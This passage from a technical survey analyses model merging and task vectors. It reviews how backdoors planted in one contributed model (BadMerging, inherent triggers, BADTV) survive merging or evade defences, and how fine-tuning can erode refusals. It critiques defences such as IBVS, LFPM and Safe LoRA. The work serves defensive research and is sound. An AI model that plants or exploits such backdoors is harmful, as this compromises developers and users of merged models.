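where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the distance moved. The bound applies only to weights that lie between the two networks. TBAR moves the weights from $\theta_b$ in the direction away from $\theta_{b+t}$, outside that range, so the bound offers no guarantee for subtraction.

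## Merging backdoored models with clean ones

Merging moves a network's weights to a point between existing models, whereas subtraction pushes them beyond. A developer who averages $n$ networks fine-tuned from the same starting weights $\theta_0$ gets

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_0+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tau_i$$

Suppose we average $n$ networks fine-tuned for the same task, and only the first has a backdoor. Its task vector is $\tau_1=\tau_c+v$, where $v$ is the backdoor's part. Averaging keeps the clean part at roughly full strength but shrinks $v$ to $v/n$. A backdoor that depends only on $v$ should therefore fade as $n$ grows. If it survives, either $v$ is strong enough to work at a fraction of its size, or something the models share reinforces it.

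The two-weight model from the theory section can produce both outcomes. The poisoned weights are $(1,-2)$ and the clean weights are $(1,0)$, so averaging one poisoned network with $n-1$ clean ones gives $(1,-2/n)$ and a triggered output of $1-2/n$. That output is positive, and so correct, once the merge includes at least two clean networks. But if the second weight was already $-1.5$ before fine-tuning, and clean training left it unchanged because clean images don't use it, then every clean network outputs $1-1.5=-0.5$ on the triggered input, which is the attacker's class. Averaging can't correct this, and neither can subtracting the backdoor's vector, which contains only the change from $-1.5$ to $-2$.

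### Early results on dilution

*Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) proposed averaging models' weights as a defence against backdoors. The researchers planted a different backdoor in each of five copies of BERT, a small language model, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Averaging the five with one clean network reduced the mean attack success rate (ASR) from 95.0% to 23.1%. A clean network scored 18.4%, because it misclassifies some of the altered sentences even without a backdoor. Arora and colleagues attribute the drop to each backdoor being in the minority in the merged model.

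Their results also show that $1/n$ is only part of the explanation. A backdoor triggered by rare words kept an ASR of 59.3% after averaging with one clean network trained on the same dataset, 78.0% with one trained on Amazon reviews, and 99.5% with one trained on IMDB film reviews. The backdoor's coefficient was one half in all three cases, so the difference must come from how the clean networks affect triggered sentences. Full weight disentanglement would rule out any such effect.

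*BadMerging* (2024) showed that an attacker could compromise a merged model by contributing one backdoored model, without knowing how the developer would merge the models.

### Backdoor vectors

To study why some backdoors survive, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, isolate the backdoor by comparing two networks fine-tuned on the same task, one with the backdoor and one without:

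$$\text{BV}=\theta_{\text{backdoored}}-\theta_{\text{clean}}$$

This backdoor vector differs from TBAR's trigger vector, which comes from training the backdoored network further on triggered images. Two runs of clean training end at different weights, so the backdoor vector includes the difference between the runs as well as $v$. That difference is substantial, since the task vectors of networks fine-tuned on the same task had an average cosine similarity of only 0.54 to 0.56.

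Pawlak and colleagues added $\lambda\,\text{BV}$ to the clean CLIP network and varied $\lambda$. ASR rose sharply with $\lambda$ while clean accuracy (CA) stayed stable. This supports the half of the linear condition needed for removal, that the backdoor's vector has little effect on clean images. But the stable CA is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the formula gives the two original networks at $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=1$, both of which are accurate, and averages of networks trained on the same task tend to stay accurate too.

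### Triggers that exploit the base model

The same researchers distinguish two kinds of trigger. An injected trigger is a fixed pattern, such as a white square, that the network learns to respond to only through poisoned training. An inherent trigger, the kind BadMerging uses, is a pattern that the attacker has optimised against the public pre-trained model to exploit a weakness that every model fine-tuned from those weights may inherit.

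The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) after merging one backdoored network with clean ones. ImageNet100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Each network had a coefficient of 0.1 in merges of ten networks and 0.2 in merges of six.

| Merge | Injected, CIFAR100 | Injected, ImageNet100 | Inherent, CIFAR100 | Inherent, ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten networks, same task, ViT-B/32 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 27.29 | 84.01 |
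| Ten networks, same task, ViT-L/14 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Ten networks, same task, ConvNeXt | 1.06 | 0.16 | 11.03 | 3.97 |
| Six networks, same task, ViT-B/32 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 34.94 | 96.95 |
| Six networks, different tasks, ViT-B/32 | 2.04 | 0.67 | 99.92 | 99.89 |

Merging disabled the injected trigger in every case. In ViT-B/32 the inherent trigger often survived, and it had some effect even when all the merged networks were clean. It hardly survived in ViT-L/14. Pawlak and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the size of the patch relative to the model's small image tiles.

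The last two rows show the same pattern as the language models. The backdoored network had the same coefficient in both rows, but on CIFAR100 the inherent trigger's ASR was 35% when the other networks were trained on CIFAR100 and almost 100% when they were trained on other tasks. Only clean networks for the same task push triggered images back towards the right answer. The ASR after dilution therefore reflects the backdoor's strength relative to the clean task, and a low ASR doesn't establish that the two are disentangled.

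Zhu, Hu and colleagues provide independent evidence of inherited weaknesses. In their main experiment, the attacker contributed a CIFAR100 model with a trigger aimed at another contributor's task, recognising models of car. Even before merging, the clean car classifier assigned 79.3% of triggered images to the attacker's class. The merged model assigned 98.4% to it. The trigger also changed between 31% and 56% of predictions in the four other clean models.

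An inherited weakness can't explain every case. When the target task was CIFAR-10, the clean classifier's ASR was 10.6%, about the share of images that belong to the attacker's class anyway, but the merged model's was 100%. In ViT-L/14, the clean car classifier had an ASR of 0.4% and the merged model 85.0%. The contributed backdoor seems to account for most of the attack's success in both cases, although a merged model may also regain weaknesses that fine-tuning on one task had suppressed.

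A strong enough injected trigger can survive as well. When Pawlak and colleagues combined several backdoor vectors into one stronger vector, the fixed pattern reached an ASR of 100% in merges of six networks trained on the same task, and accuracy fell by less than one point. With ten networks, it reached only 12% on CIFAR100 and 29% on ImageNet100. Whether merging removes a backdoor thus depends partly on the size of the backdoor's vector, which a developer who receives a model from a stranger doesn't know.

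### Transfer between backdoors

If two backdoors were disentangled, adding the vector of one would not change how well the other's trigger works. Pawlak and colleagues tested this by adding a second backdoor vector to a network and measuring the first backdoor's attack success rate (ASR). They call an increase in ASR positive transfer.

In ViT-B/32, transfer was strong between backdoors that differed only in random seed or patch location. It was weaker between backdoors with different target classes or different training tasks. One explanation is that the vectors change how the network processes patches in general. Another is that each vector raises the score of its target class whenever something unusual appears in the image, which would also explain why transfer weakens when the target changes. TBAR's vectors removed backdoors with a different target class, which favours the first explanation,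 but those backdoors shared exactly the same trigger.

Transfer was also asymmetric. The vector for a fixed pattern strengthened the BadMerging backdoor, but the BadMerging vector did not strengthen the backdoor with the fixed pattern. Similarly, the vector for a patch covering 0.5% of the image strengthened the backdoor with a 1% patch much more than the reverse. Measures that give one number for both directions, such as cosine similarity, can't represent this.

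These results are evidence against backdoors being fully separable from one another, but not against their being separable from clean behaviour. The overlap between backdoors is useful to a defender because a vector from a known backdoor might weaken an unknown one.

### Checking the cosine similarities

Pawlak and colleagues also cite cosine similarity as evidence that inherent triggers share a structure. They report these averages:

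| Vectors compared | CIFAR100 | ImageNet100 | TinyImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task vectors, same task | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Backdoor vectors, BadMerging | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Backdoor vectors, BadNets | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Backdoor vectors, BadMerging and BadNets | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

For vectors with millions of entries these values look very high. But a backdoor vector is a difference between two networks, and two differences that share a network are similar automatically. Let $b$ be the weights of one backdoored network, and let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the weights of two clean networks at the same distance $d$ from it. Then

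$$\cos(b-c_1,\;b-c_2)=1-\frac{\lVert c_1-c_2\rVert^2}{2d^2}$$

If the three networks are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, so the angle between $b-c_1$ and $b-c_2$ is 60 degrees and its cosine is 0.5. This holds even if $b$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are independent vectors of equal length with no structure in common. If the comparison instead uses four separate networks, the baseline for the cosine between $b_1-c_1$ and $b_2-c_2$ is 0.

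The right baseline depends on which pairs of vectors were compared, which the paper doesn't specify. Its text describes combining multiple attacks, but its algorithm subtracts several clean task vectors from a single backdoored one. If the reported cosines come from vectors built that way, the right baseline is 0.5. The cosines would then measure only how far the backdoored network lies from the clean networks relative to the distance between the clean ones, not how one attack compares with another. That ratio would be 1.12 to 1.35 for BadMerging and 0.90 to 0.97 for BadNets.

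The bottom row pairs two different attacks, so those vectors can't share a backdoored network. They could share a clean one, which would give the same baseline of 0.5. The CIFAR100 value is 0.503.

The comparison with ordinary task vectors has the same problem. Pawlak and colleagues point out that BadMerging's backdoor vectors are more similar to each other than task vectors for the same task are. But those task vectors come from separately fine-tuned networks, whereas the backdoor vectors may have a network in common. Unless each pair of backdoor vectors came from four separate networks, the cosines are not evidence of shared structure, which leaves only the transfer and subtraction experiments as evidence. Even a real similarity would not show how the vectors affect outputs, as the theory section explained.

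### Subtracting a simple backdoor to weaken an unknown one

Pawlak and colleagues propose a defence, Injection BV Subtraction (IBVS), that relies on transfer between backdoors. The defender plants a simple backdoor in a network, computes the backdoor's vector and subtracts a multiple of it from the merged model. The defender doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger, target class or data.

IBVS weakened BadMerging but did not eliminate it. In merges of ten ViT-B/32 networks, subtracting half the vector reduced ASR from 27.3% to 11.1% on CIFAR100 and from 84.0% to 50.7% on ImageNet100, while CA fell by about 0.7 points on both. Subtracting a tenth of the vector for a white square did not reduce CA, but it lowered ASR by only 1.7 points on CIFAR100 and 5.2 points on ImageNet100. Against the strengthened BadMerging vectors, subtracting 0.3 times the white-square vector left ASR at 94.7% on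 CIFAR100 and 99.8% on ImageNet100.

The reductions suggest that dissimilar triggers depend on some of the same weights. But an attack that has only partly survived merging may be weakened by any change to the weights, so the experiment would be more convincing with a random vector of the same size as a control, like the one Ilharco and colleagues used. Pawlak and colleagues describe IBVS as a simple baseline rather than a robust solution.

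Zhu, Hu and colleagues tested IBVS on merges of six different tasks and found a much larger loss of accuracy. Average CA fell from 63.6% to 42.9%, while ASR fell only from 98.4% to 64.2%. Accuracy fell by 39.6 points on satellite images and 31.2 points on CIFAR100, but by only 5.5 points on pet breeds. In ViT-L/14, the subtraction lowered CA by 6.3 points and raised ASR from 85.0% to 90.3%.

This fits their argument against editing the weights directly. However, they subtracted twice the vector, compared with 0.1 to 0.5 times in the original experiments, and the theory predicts interference at large coefficients. The merges also differed. Ten networks that all perform the same task support one another's clean accuracy, but in a merge of six tasks, each ability comes mainly from one network.

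A poor estimate of the backdoor's vector could also explain the result. TBAR removed a BadMerging backdoor from a merged CLIP model with a loss of about half a point of accuracy, using a vector estimated from images with the real trigger. Subtracting weights seems to lower accuracy much more when the defender has only a generic vector and has to scale it up until the attack weakens.

Subtracting a task vector carries a different risk if the vector comes from someone else. *BADTV* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports backdoored task vectors that compromise a model whether the developer adds or subtracts them.

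### A defence based on features

Zhu, Hu and colleagues propose an alternative to subtraction called Linear Feature Path Minimization (LFPM), which merges the backdoored network with a second network that resists the backdoor. LFPM needs ordinary labelled images, but none that contain the backdoor trigger. They used 10,000 images from ImageNet.

In its first stage, LFPM searches for a substitute for the trigger. It splits the merged model's 512-dimensional image features into a 16-dimensional "adversarial" subspace and an orthogonal remainder, chosen so that the remainder is enough to classify images correctly and the adversarial part is not. It then learns a prompt, a small set of extra inputs to the network, that changes the adversarial part as much as possible and leaves the remainder almost unchanged.

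The second stage trains the new network to classify images correctly with and without the prompt. The training also covers mixtures of the new network's features and the compromised network's. This prepares it for merging, which approximately averages the two networks' features as well as their weights. If $\Delta\theta_m$ is the compromised model's total weight change and $\Delta\theta_a$ is the new network's, the repaired model is

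$$\theta'=\theta_0+(1-\alpha)\,\Delta\theta_m+\alpha\,\Delta\theta_a$$

With $\alpha$ set to 0.5 for BadMerging, the repair also halves the backdoor's vector, as averaging with one clean model would. The repair preserves ordinary abilities better than this halving suggests, partly because the new network is itself merged with the compromised one at the start of the second stage.

The table gives average CA followed by ASR on the target task. PAM is an existing training method for finding weights whose performance is insensitive to small changes, and here it used the same prompted images as LFPM. The LoRA column shows results for LoBAM, an attack that uses low-rank fine-tuning. In the last column, the attacker tried to evade LFPM by entangling clean and backdoor features.

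| Defence | BadMerging, ViT-B/32 | LoRA attack, ViT-B/32 | BadMerging, ViT-L/14 | Adaptive attack, ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 / 98.4 | 58.4 / 86.1 | 65.0 / 85.0 | 62.7 / 100.0 |
| IBVS | 42.9 / 64.2 | 38.8 / 8.6 | 58.7 / 90.3 | 44.0 / 80.1 |
| PAM | 46.7 / 4.4 | 52.2 / 3.1 | 56.6 / 23.6 | 49.1 / 18.1 |
| LFPM | 58.7 / 0.5 | 54.5 / 3.8 | 61.9 / 0.9 | 57.1 / 2.4 |

LFPM reduced ASR below 4% in all four settings and lowered average CA by 3.1 to 5.6 points. PAM's results against BadMerging in ViT-B/32 suggest that the prompted images account for much of the fall in ASR there, and that LFPM's further training mainly protects CA. In the first column, CA was almost unchanged on CIFAR100, scenes and pets, but it still fell by 16.5 points on satellite images and 9.8 points on traffic signs.

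These results don't show that clean and backdoor features occupy orthogonal subspaces. Zhu, Hu and colleagues prove a lemma about orthogonality, but it applies to the repaired model. The last layer computes class scores as $W^\top z$ plus a constant, where $z$ is the feature vector. If a change $\Delta z$ in the features leaves the scores the same, then $W^\top\Delta z=0$, so $\Delta z$ is orthogonal to the directions that the classifier uses. In the compromised model, the trigger changes the predicted class, so $W^\top\Delta z$ can't be zero. The trigger must therefore move the features at least partly along directions that the classifier also uses for clean images.

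## Measured interference between task vectors in language models

Most experiments so far have used classifiers, where two networks either choose the same class or don't. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so one task vector can alter the effect of another without changing the most likely token. Zhu and colleagues measured these smaller changes for pairs of benign skills in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, a preprint from August 2026. Their measure, the interaction ratio, is more sensitive than the disentanglement error, but it measures a different property.

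### The interaction ratio

The measurement starts with two task vectors, $\Delta_a$ and $\Delta_b$, and a 7×7 grid of coefficients:

$$\theta(\alpha,\beta)=\theta_0+\alpha\Delta_a+\beta\Delta_b,\qquad \alpha,\beta\in\{0,\,0.2,\,\dots,\,1.2\}$$

At 13 of the 49 grid points, at least one coefficient is zero, so these points cover the base model and each vector on its own. The other 36 points combine both vectors.

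For a prompt $x$, let $\ell_{\alpha,\beta}(x)$ be the model's logits, the scores that it converts into probabilities. If the two vectors don't interact, their effects on the logits add up:

$$\ell_{\text{add}}=\ell_{\alpha,0}+\ell_{0,\beta}-\ell_{0,0}$$

The last term removes the base model's logits, which the sum would otherwise count twice. The prediction uses the measured output of each vector at its own coefficient, so it remains valid if doubling a coefficient doesn't double the effect.

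The next step compares the predicted probabilities with the merged model's actual ones, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ with average $m$, this is

$$\text{JSD}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_v p_v\ln\frac{p_v}{m_v}+\tfrac12\sum_v q_v\ln\frac{q_v}{m_v}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. It is 0 for identical distributions and at most $\ln 2\approx0.69$. Let $I$ be the divergence between the merged model and the additive prediction, and $M$ the divergence between the merged model and the base model. The interaction ratio is

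$$R=\frac{\text{average of } I}{\text{average of } M}$$

with both averages taken over prompts and the 36 combined grid points. It expresses the non-additive part of the change relative to the whole change.

For example, suppose the vocabulary contains only "yes" and "no", and we look at one prompt and one grid point. The base model gives each word 50%. Vector $a$ alone raises "yes" to 80%, which is odds of 4 to 1, and vector $b$ alone raises it to 67%, or 2 to 1. Adding logits multiplies odds, so the additive prediction is 8 to 1, or 88.9%. The ratio then depends on what the merged model does:

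| Merged model's probability of "yes" | $I$ | $M$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88.9% | 0 | 0.0945 | 0% |
| 85.0% | 0.0017 | 0.0727 | 2.3% |
| 80.0% | 0.0076 | 0.0507 | 15.0% |

"Yes" is the most likely word in every row, so a measure that counts changed predictions would find no difference between them.

However, two vectors can disrupt each other's tasks even when the ratio $R$ is zero. Suppose instead that vector $b$ alone lowers the odds of "yes" to 1 to 8. The additive prediction is then $4\times\frac18$, or odds of 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. If the merged model gives exactly 33%, $R$ is zero, yet $b$ has reversed the answer that $a$ produced. $R$ measures only the non-linear interaction, which grows with the product of the two coefficients, so in a linearised model it is zero for every pair of vectors, including pairs that badly disrupt each other. Weight disentanglement also rules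 out additive effects on the other task's inputs.

### The models and tasks

Zhu and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion weights and a Llama-3.1 model with 8 billion. They trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter for each task on 3,000 examples and repeated the training with three random seeds. The first four tasks were mathematics, code, following general instructions and giving safe responses. They measured $R$ separately on 60 held-out prompts of each type, using the probabilities for the first token of the answer.

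They also rescaled all the task vectors to a common length. Without this step, shorter vectors would appear to interact less. When the changes are small, halving both vectors cuts the non-additive part of the logits to a quarter. The divergence is roughly quadratic in the logits, so $I$ falls to a sixteenth, while $M$ and $R$ each fall to a quarter. Rescaling equalises the vectors' lengths but not the size of their effects on the output, so a vector that changes the output more per unit of length may still have a higher $R$.

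The "safety" vector comes from training on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for teaching models to respond safely. It is not a vector for harmful behaviour, and the study didn't test whether the merged models complied with harmful requests. All the coefficients were zero or positive, so the study only tested adding skills, not subtracting them.

### Interference depends on the prompt

The main comparison is between pairing the code vector with the safety vector and pairing it with the mathematics vector. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, $R$ on code prompts was 8.5% with safety and 2.5% with mathematics, a difference of 6.0 percentage points. The table gives the corresponding differences for other prompts and models.

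| Model | Weights trained | Code prompts | Instruction prompts | Mathematics prompts | Safety prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | LoRA | 6.2 | 5.3 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | all | 4.4 | 3.0 | — | — |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | LoRA | 6.0 | 7.6 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA | 9.5 | 10.6 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA | 4.9 | 5.3 | — | — |

On code and instruction prompts, the safety vector interacted more with the code vector than the mathematics vector did. The 95% interval for this difference excluded zero in every model. On mathematics prompts, the difference was close to zero in the two smaller models. So we can't call two vectors compatible or incompatible without specifying the inputs.

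The result for mathematics prompts partly reflects the normalisation. In the 1.5B model, the non-additive change $I$ on these prompts was 2.4 times as large for code and safety as for code and mathematics, but the total change $M$ was also 2.3 times as large, so the ratios were almost equal.

The difference was largest in the 7B model on code, instruction and mathematics prompts, but largest in the 0.5B model on safety prompts. In CLIP, larger models had larger regions of low disentanglement error. The language-model figures compare one pair with another on a different measure, so they don't contradict the CLIP result, but the two findings together mean that we can't assume interference shrinks as models grow.

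For comparison, a random direction of the same length had an $R$ of only 0.1% to 0.5% with the code vectors. Two code vectors from different training seeds had an average $R$ of 9.3% on code prompts, the highest of these comparisons, although Zhu and colleagues had predicted a value near zero. They interpret this as a sign that interference is greater between more closely related tasks, but they note that adding two vectors for the same task also doubles the movement in one direction, where the model's response may level off. A high $R$ doesn't necessarily mean that merging did any harm. If each vector raises the probability of the right token from 50% to 90%, for instance, the additive prediction is 98.8%, so a merged model that reaches 95% is non-additive but still better than either vector alone.

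Relatedness may also not explain the main result, since safe responses aren't obviously more closely related to code than mathematics is. The result may instead occur because the safety vector changes the output on a wider range of prompts.

### Predicting interference for unseen pairs

If interference follows a pattern, it should be predictable for new tasks. Before training adapters for summarisation and for translation from English to French, Zhu and colleagues recorded their predictions of which pairs would interact most. They expected each new task to have a high $R$ with safety and with instructions, a middling $R$ with code and a low $R$ with mathematics. Comparing each of the four "high" pairs with each of the two "low" pairs gives eight comparisons.

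All eight predictions were correct when $R$ was averaged over six types of prompt. The four high pairs ranged from 9.4% to 16.6%, and the two low pairs were at 6.1% and 8.5%. The middle category was less distinct, because high pairs exceeded middle pairs in only five of eight comparisons.

The eight correct predictions are weaker evidence than eight independent ones would be, because the pairs share task vectors. To allow for this, the researchers kept the measurements fixed and reassigned the labels "high", "high", "middle" and "low" among the four original tasks. Of the $4!/2!=12$ possible assignments, only the actual one yields eight correct predictions, so the exact $p$-value is $1/12$, or 0.083, the lowest this design could give. The researchers dated their predictions but did not lodge them with an outside registry.

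The accuracy of the predictions again depended on the prompt. They were right in every comparison on instruction, safety and summarisation prompts, but in only half of those on code prompts and 37.5% of those on mathematics prompts. For the safety and translation pair, $R$ ranged from 3.8% on mathematics prompts to 38.7% on summarisation prompts. A developer could use the predictions to decide which pairs to test first, but not to conclude that a given pair is safe to merge.

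### The same prompt in different formats

The format of a prompt can matter as much as its subject. Zhu and colleagues took 60 coding problems from public benchmarks and presented each in three formats: without a template, in the Alpaca instruction template used to train the adapters, and in ChatML, a chat template not used in their training. The table gives the difference in $R$ between the two main pairs in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

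| Format | Difference (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No template | 6.9 | 3.7 to 10.9 |
| Alpaca (used in training) | 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.9 |
| ChatML (not used in training) | 12.5 | 7.7 to 20.9 |

The difference almost disappeared in the training template. The researchers had predicted that it would also disappear in ChatML, but it nearly doubled.

*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026), a companion preprint by the first author, traces the drop mainly to the denominator of $R$. The training template raised the average $M$ from about 0.025 to 0.32, because the adapters change the model's output much more in the format they were trained on. The interaction did not shrink. An $I$ of 0.002 would give an $R$ of 8% without the template and 0.6% with it. Two other instruction templates had a similar effect, while an unrelated prefix of the same length increased both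 $I$ and $M$.

Zhu and colleagues describe the template as hiding interference. That is accurate for the absolute size of the interaction, but the interaction is also a very small part of the adapters' effect in that template. The absolute size is more useful to a developer who cares about how far the output moves from the prediction, while the relative size is more useful to one who cares about the share of the change that is non-additive.

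In either case, a test in the training template can't show that two vectors won't interact in another format. Many evaluations of merged models use instruction templates, but users may not. A developer who finds no interference should repeat the test on prompts without the template and on the types of input the model will receive in use. A developer who subtracts a harmful vector should likewise check useful abilities in more than one format, although neither preprint tested that case.

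The reassuring result for two vectors doesn't extend to larger merges. In the training template, Zhu measured an average $R$ of 0.3% when merging two tasks at full strength, 19.8% with four and 82.1% with six.

Tests of working code were inconclusive. Zhu and colleagues scored each merged model by the share of its programs that passed all their tests on the first attempt, then calculated the non-additive part of that score. The difference between the two pairs was 4.1 points on one benchmark, with an interval from −2.4 to 12.6, and −0.1 on the other, so these benchmarks could miss a moderate amount of interference. The first token may also be unrepresentative of a whole answer. When the researchers measured $R$ over complete reference answers to public problems, the difference was 3.7 points for code, compared with 6.9 at the first token, and 1.9 points for mathematics, compared with almost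 none at the first token.

### Does the interaction cause the damage?

A merged model can fail even if its vectors don't interact, as in the example where $b$ reversed $a$'s answer. Zhu tested whether this happens in practice by merging six task vectors in Qwen2.5-1.5B with a coefficient of 1.5. Scores on code problems fell from about 0.9 with one vector to 0.40, 0.19 and 0.67 across the three seeds.

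Zhu then removed the interaction from the model's internal activations. At a given layer, let $h_{\text{merged}}$ be the activations of the merged model, $h_0$ those of the base model and $h_t$ those of the model with only vector $t$. The interaction is the part that the separate effects don't explain:

$$h_{\text{merged}}-\Big(h_0+\sum_{t=1}^{6}(h_t-h_0)\Big)$$

Subtracting it at the end of the prompt, at the last layer tested, did not change the code scores in any of the three seeds. In a stronger version, Zhu kept the activations at their additive values throughout the prompt and the answer, and the scores were still only 0.25 to 0.39. This suggests the vectors' separate effects were enough to break the model.

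The evidence isn't entirely clear. The interaction in the first test was about twice as large as the merged model's own activations, so removing it was a drastic change that could itself have caused damage. Removing less of it in that test also repaired almost nothing. But removing a quarter of the interaction throughout the answer raised code scores in all three seeds, although it made the model's output less like that of a model trained on the single task. Zhu does not explain this result.

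$R$ also predicted poorly which merging method would work best. In the same six-task setting, TIES had the highest average code score (0.84) and the highest $R$ (93%), while plain addition scored 0.42 with an $R$ of 64%. TIES doesn't simply add vectors, so its additive prediction is hard to interpret. But even when Zhu used the same additive prediction for all four methods, $R$ barely differed between them, while code scores varied widely. $R$ did better in the 7B model, where it ranked the methods correctly in seven of nine settings. The distance between the merged model's activations and those of the single-task models was more reliable, and ranked the methods almost perfectly in the settings where merging did the most damage.

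### Whether weights predict interference

Predicting interference from the weights alone would avoid having to run the merged model. Zhu and colleagues checked whether task vectors for the same task cluster together. In the 1.5B model, the average cosine similarity was only 0.018 higher within tasks than between them. A vector's nearest neighbour belonged to the same task 44% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. In the 0.5B model, they found no statistically significant clustering, yet the difference in $R$ between the two main pairs on code prompts was just as large as in the 1.5B model.

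This shows that interference can have a clear pattern where clustering is undetectable. It's only indirect evidence about prediction, because it doesn't compare each pair's cosine similarity with its $R$. Zhu made that comparison for nine unseen pairs and found a weak rank correlation of 0.25. The accumulated size of the interaction inside the model had a stronger correlation, about 0.65, but measuring it requires running the merged model. With only nine pairs, even this correlation wasn't statistically significant.

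In a June 2026 preprint, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues studied interference by comparing two ways of merging adapters. They wanted to give each user of a model only the knowledge that user is authorised to see, so they trained one adapter per subject and merged the permitted ones. Their adapters used DoRA, a variant of LoRA that separates the direction of a weight change from its magnitude. The first method was ordinary averaging, and the second averaged the directions and magnitudes separately. They reasoned that the second should work better if overlapping directions were the main cause of interference.

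The researchers merged two or three adapters for subjects in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, using Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Average accuracy was about 0.5% for Llama and 1.2% for Mistral with either method, and the methods never differed by more than 0.012 percentage points. They conclude that interference comes from the non-linear processing that the adapters share, not from the angles between them.

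There are other reasons for caution besides the very low accuracy. The paper attributes the matching results to nearly collinear adapter directions, but the average cosine similarity was about 0.15 in Llama and 0.10 in Mistral, which corresponds to angles above 80°. The adapters' magnitudes may be a simpler explanation. If two adapters have equal magnitudes, both methods produce a change in the same direction, whatever the angle between the adapters, and the results differ only in length. The directions can differ only if the magnitudes are unequal, so the experiment is a weak test of whether angles matter. It is also unclear how much a single SimpleQA adapter helps, since the paper reports its average gain as 1.1 percentage points in one comparison and 11.8 in another.

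Better evidence comes from image models. In *Demystifying Mergeability*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP on 20 image-classification tasks and merged all 190 pairs with five methods. They combined 28 measurements of each pair into a linear score and tested how well it predicted accuracy after merging for pairs that included a new task. The correlation was between 0.45 and 0.70, depending on the model and the method, so merging success is partly predictable, though no single measurement was sufficient.

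The most useful measurements compared the two models' loss gradients, which require a few example inputs as well as the weights. Leaving out these measurements lowered the average correlation by 0.13 to 0.15, while leaving out the angles and distances between task vectors lowered it by about 0.01. Zhou and colleagues found that more overlap between the main input directions of two weight changes went with higher accuracy after merging in the fitted scores for all five methods, which is the opposite of what the orthogonality argument suggests.

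## Overlap and projection tests for safety in language models

Several defences for language models rely on the orthogonality argument that the CLIP merging scores contradicted. They are based on the assumption that safety, which in these studies mostly means refusing harmful requests, has its own subspace of the weights. If it does, a developer could protect that subspace while fine-tuning a model for a new task, or repair it afterwards.

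Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data are harmless. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse rose from 3% to 87%.

### Safe LoRA and SaLoRA

Safe LoRA takes its subspace from the difference between a chat model and the base model it came from. For each layer, Hsu and colleagues compute an "alignment matrix":

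$$V=W_{\text{aligned}}-W_{\text{unaligned}}$$

This is a task vector for all of the chat training, so it includes following instructions as well as refusing harmful ones. After someone fine-tunes the chat model with LoRA, the method compares each layer's update $\Delta W$ with its projection onto the columns of $V$:

$$\hat C\,\Delta W,\qquad \hat C=V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$$

The projected version replaces the original if the cosine similarity between them is below a threshold. The method needs no data or further training.

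The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B. Each cell gives usefulness followed by harmfulness, which GPT-4 rated from 1 (safest) to 5. Usefulness is a conversation score out of 10 in the first and last rows, and word overlap with reference summaries, in per cent, in the middle row.

| Fine-tuning data | Original model | After LoRA | After Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 6.31 / 1.06 | 4.54 / 4.66 | 6.34 / 1.06 |
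| 1,000 dialogues to summarise, 100 harmful examples | 34.0 / 1.06 | 50.7 / 2.63 | 49.8 / 1.30 |
| Alpaca | 6.31 / 1.06 | 5.06 / 2.25 | 5.62 / 1.09 |

These results don't establish that $V$ defines a safety subspace, because the matrix that Hsu and colleagues normally use is not a projection. To save time they replace $\hat C$ with

$$C=\frac{VV^\top}{\lVert V\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert V\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Singular value decomposition shows what this matrix does. It writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts, each of which responds to one direction $v_i$ in the layer's input and produces one direction $u_i$ in its output, with strength $\sigma_i$:

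$$V=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^\top$$

The input directions are orthogonal to one another, and so are the output directions. $C$ multiplies the part of an update along output direction $u_i$ by $\sigma_i^2/\lVert V\rVert_F$, whereas a projection would multiply it by 1 or 0. $C$'s factors add up to $\lVert V\rVert_F$. In a layer with 4,096 outputs and $\lVert V\rVert_F = 4$, for example, the average factor would be about 0.001, so $C$ would delete most of the update.

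The results for purely harmful data fit this explanation. Safe LoRA altered every layer in that experiment, and the model's scores returned nearly to where they started. With Llama-3-8B, fine-tuning had raised the conversation score from 5.18 to 5.85, and Safe LoRA lowered it to 5.05.

The exact formula, by contrast, should leave the update unchanged if $V$ is square and invertible, because $\hat C$ is then the identity matrix. Yet Hsu and colleagues report that the exact version reduced harmfulness to 1.18, so the matrix they computed can't have been the identity. Rounding errors in inverting a nearly singular matrix might explain the difference.

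The summarisation experiment is better evidence of separability. Safe LoRA altered only about 11% of the layers. This removed most of the added harmfulness and lowered summary quality by less than one point. The harm therefore depended on updates in a few layers that were hardly needed for summarisation. A control that deleted the updates in those layers would show whether $V$ does more than select the layers.

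SaLoRA derives its subspace from the model's behaviour. Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, pass about 300 harmful prompts with safe responses through the chat model and find the 32 strongest directions in each layer's output. If the columns of $U_C$ are those directions, the adapter's update becomes

$$\Delta W=(I-U_CU_C^\top)BA$$

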